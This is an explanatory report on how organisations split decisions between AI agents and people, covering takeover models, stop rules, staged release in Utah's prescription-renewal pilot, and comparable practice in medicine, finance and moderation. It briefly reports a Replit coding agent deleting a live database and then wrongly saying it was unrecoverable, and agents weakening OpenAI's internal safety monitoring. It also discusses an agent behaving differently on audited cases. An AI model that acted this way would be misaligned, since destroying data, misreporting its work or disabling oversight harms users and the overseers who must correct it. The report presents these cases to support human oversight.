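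How often users interrupt an agent doesn't show how well they catch its mistakes. Suppose ten of 100 turns contain a serious mistake. A user who interrupted nine turns at random would catch about one mistake, while a skilled user who also interrupted nine might catch eight, yet both would have an interruption rate of 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone, which could be negligent or right depending on what those steps contained.

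Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Many interruptions, then, had little to do with catching errors. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions can accompany better results. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of supervision, whether it is high or low.

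To measure skill, a researcher would need to know which turns contained mistakes and how soon the user stopped them. The retailer could do this by planting wrong refunds among the day's payments and recording how many its staff reverse before the money leaves. It shouldn't assume that its staff will improve as programmers may have, because no one can run a test to find out whether a parcel arrived. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before release.

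### When to take control and when to give it back

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who can move work between an autonomous agent and a person assisted by AI. It starts from the premise that an agent's errors tend to cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can then lead it to another wrong diagnosis.

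They represent this with a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

current rate = baseline rate + the remaining effect of each past incident.

Suppose the baseline rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises the rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour. Just after two incidents in quick succession, the rate is 0.9. Three hours later, if there have been no more incidents, it has fallen to 0.2.

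In the model, false beliefs about the situation are separate from invalid actions, but either can lead to the other. While in charge, the supervisor chooses how carefully to check the AI's work, and checking is assumed to make one incident less likely to lead to another. The best policy balances the benefits of the project against the costs of working, checking, incidents and handovers. After a cluster of incidents, the supervisor becomes more inclined to take over. When few incidents occur under human control, the supervisor checks less and becomes more inclined to hand the work back.

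The supervisor sets the urgency of a switch but not its exact time. With an urgency of 0.5 per hour, the average wait is two hours, and the chance of a switch within the first hour is about 39%. That delay may be acceptable for reallocating staff, but Yan and colleagues say the method is not an emergency stop.

In their simulations, this policy scored better than leaving everything to the AI or everything to the person. When the AI started in charge, raising the effect of past incidents from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal level increased the share of time under human control from 0.9% to 73.6%. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level had a similarly large effect, reducing human time from 76.0% to 13.7%. Higher handover fees made the supervisor wait longer before switching away from whichever side started in charge.

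Records from real agents provide some evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two datasets. One covered coding sessions, with 52 incidents in the 78 test sessions, and the other covered 9,017 decisions, with 270 failures. They call the analyses exploratory and the labels in the coding data provisional. The evidence that taking over helps comes only from the simulations, in which the researchers set how well checking works.

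A refund desk could use a crude version. Each confirmed serious mistake adds one point to a score, which halves every day. Staff take over a category of refunds when the score reaches 2 and hand it back to the agent when the score falls below 0.5. Three mistakes in one morning would give a score of 3, then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 on the next three days, so staff would keep the work for three days. The two thresholds prevent the work from going back and forth when the score hovers around one number.

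Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for refunds. The first is that the effect of an incident fades. Refund mistakes may cluster because of a lasting cause, such as the new courier code, which waiting three days won't fix, so the retailer should require a fix as well as a low score. The second is that the supervisor notices incidents promptly, but a refund mistake may take days to surface. During human control, the agent should keep making proposals, which should have no effect until staff have compared them with their own decisions. Without these proposals, a period with no incidents would show only that the agent had no chance to make a mistake.

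### Stop rules

Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they needed thresholds that trigger action, and that it was often unclear what to do when monitoring found an anomaly. A stop rule settles this in advance by specifying which signal triggers a stop, what stops, and who may restart it.

| Signal | What happens immediately | Who restarts, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The day's refunds reach the cap | The payment service holds further refunds | The duty manager, after checking the largest payments |
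| The cusum total reaches 10 | Payments in group B wait 24 hours, and auditors double their sample | The refund manager, once someone has found the cause |
| One refund goes to a stranger's card | Refunds through that payment route stop | An engineer, after a fix and a test |
| No records arrive from the agent for 15 minutes | All payments stop | An engineer, after recovering the missing records |

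The amount of evidence needed to trigger a rule should depend on the harm. One payment to a stranger's card is enough to stop that route, because another could follow within seconds. A slightly high number of ordinary mistakes justifies a closer look before the route is stopped.

The retailer must also be able to carry out the response. Sending all 9,000 requests to people would take 900 hours, or more than 110 full shifts, and the retailer's fifteen reviewers are already busy with group C. A 24-hour hold on group B initially needs no extra reviewers and gives staff time to cancel wrong payments before the money leaves. Software should apply the first response automatically, since a rule that takes effect only after a manager reads an email offers little protection at night.

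### Reversing and repairing past decisions

Stopping the agent prevents new mistakes but does not correct the ones it has already made. With a simple random sample, auditors find about seven of the day's 210 mistakes, so about 203 customers' cases stay wrong.

*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier state. If mistakes began when the retailer updated the agent, staff can restore the previous version. If they began when the courier changed its codes, the previous version will make the same mistakes, so staff need to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

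To repair a mistake, staff have to go back to the people it affected. If they discover the courier-code problem after five days, the agent will have handled 300 requests with the new code and wrongly refused 200 of them. Reviewers can recheck all 300 in 30 hours for $1,200 and pay the refunds the retailer owes, including to customers who never complained. They can find those requests only if the agent's records contain the evidence and the agent version behind each decision. Otherwise, they would have to recheck every refusal from those days.

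Correcting a wrong decision may not undo all its effects. If wrongly refusing a claim raised a customer's fraud score, paying the refund leaves the score too high, and the customer's next request may fail because of it. If the agent wrongly paid a claim, pursuing the customer for $40 after the bank's 24-hour recall period ends may cost more than $40, so the retailer may sensibly write off the money and correct the record.

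Staff should practise recovery before they need it, and should not rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible. Yan and colleagues recount how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and then wrongly reported that nobody could recover it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping the means of recovery outside the part of the system that a failure can affect. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because one command could delete both.

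### Keeping the monitoring out of the agent's reach

The same principle applies to alerts, logs and audits. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine work had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent can do something like this without a hostile motive. If a manager asked the refund agent to reduce unnecessary notifications, it might reasonably count the fraud alerts among them.

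The retailer should have the payment service record each refund directly, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's account. The agent can add to its log but must not have credentials to edit or delete entries. Separate software should draw the audit sample after the decisions are final, so that the agent can't behave differently in the cases people will check. Changes to an alert, a threshold or the sampling rate should require a person's approval, even when they look like routine maintenance.

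## Extending or withdrawing autonomy as evidence accumulates

The retailer divided its refunds according to how accurate the agent was on each group, and that accuracy can change. The retailer can give the agent more cases if it proves reliable, and should give it fewer if it gets worse. A new agent or a new kind of case has no track record, so the retailer needs a way to build one without making customers bear the risk.

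### Releasing an agent in stages

The usual method is *staged release*. At first, the agent escalates every decision of a given kind, and a person reviews it before it takes effect. If the results are good enough, the agent moves to supervised handling, where it acts without waiting for review and people check its decisions soon afterwards. Later, it handles these cases autonomously, and people check only a random sample.

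Suppose the retailer starts selling gift cards, and the agent has never handled a refund for one. The plan might look like this:

| Stage | Checking | Move up if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 requests | A reviewer decides each one before payment | At least 465 of the agent's proposals were right, and none would have paid a stranger | Not applicable |
| Next 1,000 requests | The agent pays at once, and a reviewer checks within the bank's 24-hour recall period | At least 930 were right | More than 100 were wrong, or one paid a stranger |
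| All later requests | Auditors check a random 5% | Not applicable | An audit fails, or the agent or its cases change |

The figure of 465 comes from the 90% cost threshold, because 465 right out of 500 (93%) is just enough to be reasonably sure that the agent's true accuracy exceeds 90%. If the agent got 56 of the first 60 right, the percentage would be about the same, but its true accuracy could easily be below 90%.

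The retailer should write these conditions down before the first request arrives. After months of decent results, everyone will want to continue, and almost any record can satisfy a condition as vague as "consistently good performance".

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is trying staged release for prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state announced what it called the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products, waived the rules that would have stopped software from authorising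 a renewal.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software looks up the latest prescription in a national database, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent laboratory tests and changes in health. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

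The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not applied strictly, because the same memo proposes requiring blood tests for one of the listed drugs, the diuretic chlorthalidone.

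The software must escalate a request to a physician if the request falls outside the guidelines, looks clinically complex or involves conflicting information, such as a different dose in the database. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to a physician.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | Escalated |
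| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Supervised, if the review is quick enough |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Autonomous, with an audit sample |

Press accounts differ from the agreement on two of these numbers. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the 250 reviews applied to each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 across the nine classes listed. The agreement covers "the first 250 patients processed through the system", so 250 is the total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% check in phase two, but under the agreement physicians review every decision in that phase and a 5–10% sample in phase three. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers could still change.

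The agreement is much less definite about what allows the pilot to advance. It lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no score that the software must reach. It also has no rule for returning to an earlier phase, although the Office can impose further safeguards or end the agreement at any time. Officials therefore have to judge when to advance the pilot and when to move it back.

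### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time, and either the first or a second physician did so 97% of the time. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, those percentages give:

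| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renewal recommended, and neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated, and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated, and the physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the cases of disagreement, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Disagreement therefore did not necessarily mean that the renewal was dangerous.

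The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though Fierce Healthcare reports that the Office has started an independent review. It also calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If the state kept to the agreement's phase-one limit, the results come from at most 250 patients, some of whom renewed several drugs. If they made 200 requests, for example, the 91% would be based on 144 recommendations, and the true rate could plausibly be between 86% and 96%.

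The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Both physicians objected to 3% of the recommended renewals. If the second had read all of them and, like the first, objected to 9%, those objections would have included another 6% that the first had approved, and both would have approved only 85%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as with each other.

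### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill needs a new clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started a drug that interacts with the first or stopped benefiting. Without that assessment, a patient could keep renewing the wrong treatment for years.

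State officials declined the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. The officials also required monthly reports from Doctronic, could modify or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the data. That answer is reasonable for phase one if the physicians read the cases carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the pilot should ever reach phase three, when no clinician would assess most renewals.

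A better argument for the later phases, made in the Office's May memo, is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny either. A covering doctor may approve a queue of refill requests after only a brief look at each, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the Office conceded that medical history matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot handles. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and tightening the rules for anticoagulants, steroids and chlorthalidone. According to the slides, one drug has since come off the list.

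The dispute then became less confrontational. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), members unanimously ratified the letter on 21 May but also voted to meet with the Office. The Office's director later described a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to a July Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. In October, the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still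 counted Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended later that month, so it could continue only with the single extension that the agreement allows.

### What 250 clean reviews can show

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors is about 1.2%, by the same calculation used earlier for account closures. At that rate, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no serious error in 250 renewals. For any large number n of clean cases, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

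| Reviews with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. A lower rate would be hard to detect. Software that averaged one serious error per 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of handling 250 without making any.

The real limit for phase one is probably higher than 1.2%. If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the software recommends renewal for 72%, physicians will see only 180 of the decisions that the software would later make alone, and the limit for those is about 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that physicians would notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the limit would double.

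A larger problem is that pooling all the drugs can leave too few cases to judge the riskier ones. If one patient in 20 takes an anticoagulant, phase one would include about 12 of them. Twelve renewals without a serious error are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 22%, and a mistake with these drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. The state could let allergy tablets advance to phase two while keeping anticoagulants in phase one until they had enough cases of their own. Counting 250 cases for each drug class, as the early report described, would have been a step in that direction.

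Less dangerous treatments need less evidence. Another Utah pilot, from Nolla Health, lets software prescribe topical acne treatments such as creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the software issues them, and then checks a weekly sample. If the first stage turned up no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3%, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for an anticoagulant.

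### Agreement with a physician and benefit to the patient

A physician's agreement with the software shows that a clinician would make the same decision from the same information. If the patient forgot to mention fainting, the physician and the software may both wrongly approve the renewal. Alan Smith, the board's chair, raised this problem at the May meeting.

The harm might also appear where the reviewers never look. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) points out that the patient's doctor gets no alert about a renewal. A drop in kidney function could be discovered months later, at a clinic whose staff don't know that software renewed the drug.

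High agreement can also understate a system's benefits. The Office cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If quick renewals kept 50 patients in 1,000 from running out of blood-pressure tablets, that benefit might outweigh the harm from several poor decisions. But after about three months, the Office wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

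To measure the benefit, the state would need to know what would have happened to similar patients without the service. People who choose to renew through a chatbot may be younger, healthier or worse served by doctors than those who don't, so comparing the two groups could mislead. The state could instead offer the service to a random half of applicants and ask the others to wait six months. It could then compare how often each group ran out of medicine and how often they went to hospital.

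### What changes when the reviewer leaves

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. During phase one, however, patients get the combined decision of the software and a physician. If the software made ten serious errors in 1,000 renewals and physicians caught eight, patients would experience two. Ending physician review would raise that to ten with the same software.

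People may also behave differently. A patient who wants to avoid an appointment may learn that mentioning dizziness leads to an escalation, and stop mentioning it. Pharmacists may rely on a physician's approval during phase one and be slow to notice when it ends. The Office also reported that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

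Phase two can reveal some of these problems because renewals reach patients before a physician sees them. The review has to be prompt to protect those patients. The state's April reply requires it "soon after the prescription is issued", but the agreement sets no deadline. A physician who reads the case the next day can phone the patient after a dose or two, but a month later the patient may have finished the bottle. Nolla's timing is clearer because its review is daily.

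The retailer could make the change more gradually by letting the agent handle a random 10% of gift-card requests without prior review, while reviewers continued to decide the rest. Auditors would then check both groups. Because the requests are split at random, a higher error rate among the agent's decisions in the unreviewed group would suggest that the agent or its customers behave differently without a reviewer.

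### When to reduce autonomy

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Test it on past cases, then review every live decision for a short period |
| A changed case mix | Escalate the cases that are new or have become more common |
| A serious error | Escalate every case that could share its cause |
| A failed audit | Go back one stage, and check the reviewers as well as the agent |

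A new model can behave very differently from the old one, as the escalation thresholds in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment showed. The retailer could run a new version on 2,000 past requests whose right answers it knows, which takes no reviewers' time. It should still have people decide the next few hundred live requests, because past requests can't include new kinds of fraud.

Doctronic's software will probably change during the pilot. The company plans to feed clinical outcomes back into training and update its safety settings regularly, but the agreement doesn't require a changed version to go back to full review. The version that reaches phase three could therefore differ from the one that physicians checked. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep". Once a customer adopts an AI system, the vendor may be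 able to make significant changes without the scrutiny the original received.

A change in the mix of cases can lower an agent's accuracy even if the agent stays the same. If damage claims without a clear photograph rose from a quarter of group B to half, the refund agent's average accuracy on the group would fall from 93% to 88%, below the 90% threshold. Doctronic's founders hope to add drugs to the list, possibly including injectables. Each new type of drug should begin in phase one, whatever phase the others have reached.

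One serious error doesn't prove that an agent is unfit. In 250 reviews, it would raise the upper limit on the serious error rate from 1.2% to about 1.9%, and the agent would need roughly 395 cases in total, with no second error, to bring the limit back down. Cases that could go wrong in the same way should go to people until someone has found and fixed the cause, but the agent can keep handling unrelated ones. The Office's proposal to remove flecainide shows that officials can narrow autonomy one drug at a time, before a patient is harmed.

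An audit can fail because the agent's error rate, calculated as described earlier, has risen, or because the reviewers missed planted errors. In the second case, the retailer can no longer trust the reviews that justified the last extension of autonomy, and should repeat that stage with better reviewers.

Returning to an earlier phase also requires more physicians. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. A company with only enough physicians to review 5% of renewals would have to do twenty times as many reviews if it returned to phase one. Unless it kept physicians in reserve, it would have to limit new requests and send patients back to their usual prescribers. The state should ask the company how it would handle a return to phase one before phase three begins.

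### Commercial pressure to escalate less

Cautious escalations take up Doctronic physicians' time and make patients wait. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to overly cautious decisions. The Office, however, called overcaution welcome in a new system and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

Reducing unnecessary escalations would be an improvement if the software could tell them from necessary ones. Suppose that, for every 1,000 requests, a looser setting prevents half of the 87 overly cautious escalations but also a tenth of the 193 appropriate ones. About 43 patients would get a faster renewal, and about 19 would get one without the physician they needed. In the first five months, neither physician agreed with about 22 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests, so the change would almost double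 doubtful renewals.

An escalation can be right even if the physician then approves the renewal. If a physician's review costs $20 and missing a bleeding risk costs $20,000, the software should escalate whenever the chance of such a risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, so most of the patients whose renewals it escalated would turn out to be fine.

The pilot's measures could encourage looser escalation settings. The agreement's first benchmark is the share of eligible requests that the software approves, which the company can raise by escalating less. Doctronic's physicians also decide which escalations count as overly cautious. Before the company adopts a new setting, independent physicians should judge a sample of the cases that the setting would no longer escalate, and the state should treat the change like a new model version.

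Some escalation rules should not be tuned at all. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software in a separate Utah pilot run by Legion Health must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

Liability can also make a company more cautious, because a company that pays for its mistakes has a reason to keep the escalations that prevent them. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memo, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

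## How the division works in medicine, finance, content moderation and driving

Hospitals, banks, social media platforms and robotaxi companies already divide decisions between software and people, in some cases more than a million times a day. Most of their software is simpler than an AI agent. A *scoring system* assigns a number or a label to a mammogram, a payment or a post, and fixed rules then determine what happens. It can misjudge a case, but it can't choose its own commands as a coding agent does, so it can't find a password and use it to delete a database. Its record is good evidence about where to place reviewers and how soon people discover mistakes, but weak evidence about how far an agent might depart from what it was meant to do.

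### Medicine: one reader or two

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the scans they read.

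The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

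Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in reading workload. Reading a scan once instead of twice halves the work, so a 44% reduction means roughly 88% of scans had a single reader.

AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence. The trial had a *non-inferiority* design, meaning it tested whether the new method was acceptably close to the old one. The researchers would accept AI support if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, which meets that criterion without establishing a reduction. There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

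The gain in sensitivity is harder to explain by chance, and it extended to invasive cancers, which have started to spread into the surrounding tissue. But the software both helped radiologists see more and reserved the second reader for the riskiest scans, and the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A hospital that copied only the sorting rule couldn't count on the same results.

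Every scan in the trial had a human reader, so each diagnosis counts as an escalated decision. The software decided autonomously only whether a scan got a second reader, and if it chose wrongly, one radiologist could still catch the cancer. The trial therefore supports matching the amount of review to the risk, but not letting software clear scans alone, which it didn't test. Suppose 40,000 low-scoring scans contained 50 cancers and the single reader found 35 of them. If nobody had read those scans, the AI group would have had up to 35 more missed cancers on top of its 82.

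Gommers drew the narrower conclusion that the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists, according to a statement carried by HealthDay (2026). HealthDay also notes that two of the authors disclosed ties to the pharmaceutical and medical technology industries.

Follow-up tests reveal false alarms in screening, but a missed cancer can take two years to appear, which makes the software difficult to monitor. A clinic that screened 20,000 women with AI support would expect about 31 interval cancers. If the software deteriorated and the rate rose by half, the clinic would see about 46, still below a three-sigma alarm threshold of about 48. To detect the decline sooner, the clinic could have a second reader check a random sample of low-scoring scans each month and count the cancers that the first reader missed.

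Among medical systems closer to an agent, Utah's Doctronic pilot plans to go further than MASAI did, by eventually leaving most prescription renewals unread.

### Finance: approve, refer or refuse

A card terminal needs an answer within seconds, so no analyst can look at a payment before the bank accepts or declines it. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its scoring system flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 legitimate ones. Checking all 5,795 at two minutes each would take analysts about 193 hours a day, and most of the customers would have left the shop before an analyst reached their case.

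The bank can instead escalate to the cardholder, by messaging them to ask whether the payment is genuine. This costs almost nothing, and the cardholder already knows the answer. Analysts can then concentrate on accepted payments that look suspicious, while the money may still be recoverable. This check fails if the thief has also stolen the cardholder's phone.

A lender has more time and can sort applications three ways, which requires two thresholds. It approves some automatically, rejects others, and refers the rest to an underwriter, a person who assesses loans.

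Suppose a lender loses $5,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $500 when one repays. Without underwriters, it should lend whenever the chance of default is below about 9%, the point where the expected loss equals the expected profit. Now suppose an underwriter costs $50 per application and prevents a fifth of the expected loss from wrong decisions.

- For an applicant with a 5% chance of default, approving the loan risks an average loss of $250 (5% of $5,000). A review saves a fifth of that, or $50, and just pays for itself.
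- For an applicant with a 50% chance of default, refusing the loan gives up an average of $250 (50% of $500). Again, a review just pays for itself.

The lender should therefore approve applications with a default risk below 5%, refuse those above 50% and refer the rest. The referral band extends much further above the 9% break-even point than below it. Defaults are so expensive that even a small risk of one justifies a review before approval, while the expected profit lost by refusing good borrowers falls only gradually as the risk rises. In the EU, the lender would also have to provide the protections of Article 22 of the GDPR to applicants it refuses automatically.

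A lender may wait months or years for a bad loan to default, and its records will probably never show that it wrongly refused someone. This is the selective labels problem again, and it is expensive to fix. The retailer can audit a refused refund for $4, but a lender can find out whether an applicant would have repaid only by making the loan. At a 50% chance of default, each trial loan would lose $2,250 on average, so 100 of them would cost $225,000.

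### Health insurance: bulk sign-offs at Cigna

Insurers similarly divide claims into those they pay, question or deny. A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna concerns denials that a doctor was formally responsible for but may not have looked at.

Members of Cigna's health plans filed the suit in July 2023 over software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, the plaintiffs cited ProPublica's reporting that PxDx denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) adds the allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

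Processing 60,000 claims takes 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. It would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, at the retailer's six minutes each. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed off on denials in batches, without considering each claim individually.

These decisions were formally escalated, because a doctor had to sign before Cigna denied a claim. If the allegations are true, the doctors were signing decisions the software had already made. An assessor can detect this kind of arrangement by dividing the hours reviewers worked by the number of cases they decided, without opening a medical file.

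Speed alone doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. Software may correctly reject a claim when the plan plainly doesn't cover that procedure for that diagnosis. But Cigna would have had little chance of finding out whether the denials were wrong. The complaint alleges that Cigna knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would produce 600 appeals. If 5% of the denials were wrong, policyholders would leave at least 14,400 of the 15,000 mistakes unappealed.

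No ruling reported in the press so far has settled whether the allegations are true. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the federal court in Sacramento refused to dismiss the whole case. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The fiduciary duty here is an obligation to act in the plan members' interest.

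Bloomberg Government calls the ruling a partial win for the plaintiffs, three of whom lacked standing to bring some of the claims. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* calls it a partial win for Cigna and says the plaintiffs had until late April to amend their complaint. The ruling determined which claims could continue but did not decide whether Cigna was liable.

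California's SB 1120 has since allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care as not medically necessary, but a clinician who signs denials in bulk could defeat the purpose of that rule too.

### Content moderation: remove first, hear appeals later

The EU's Digital Services Act makes content moderation unusually well documented. Large platforms must publish reports twice a year and record each restriction on a user's content or account in a public database. Since July 2025, the reports have had to follow standard templates.

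In content moderation, software scans and filters posts, and human moderators judge those that the software can't settle, according to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish ministry report. *Statement of reason details*, a record in the European Commission's public database, shows such a case. A platform's software flagged a video posted on 8 May 2026 for its possible effect on elections or public debate, and the record lists the decision as "Not Automated".

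Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. That is about 540,000 automatic removals a day. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

Users can appeal when software automatically removes their posts, and a successful appeal restores the post. This makes removal an unusual kind of supervised decision, because the person affected does the supervising. Users readily notice when their own posts are deleted, but they can't notice a harmful post that the software missed until it reaches someone who reports it.

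### What the platforms' error rates mean

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. These include *precision*, the share of the software's removals or other actions that were correct, and *recall*, the share of violating posts that the software caught. The miss rate is 100% minus recall. The Danish report adds what happened to users' complaints in the same period.

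| Platform | Precision | Recall | Complaints that led to a full or partial reversal | Median time to handle a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 69% | 7 hours |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 27% | 4 hours |

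Facebook also reported an *accuracy* of 100%, although by its own figures its software missed almost half of what it should have caught. Both can be true because most posts are harmless. Among a million posts with 1,000 violations, software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 violations, miss 480 and wrongly act on about 22 harmless posts. It would classify 99.95% of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for any task where the cases that matter are rare.

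YouTube's recall figure is hard to believe as stated, since it would mean that the software caught between one and two violations in every 1,000. X's low reversal rate is also misleading, because three quarters of the complaints to X never reached a decision, according to the Danish report.

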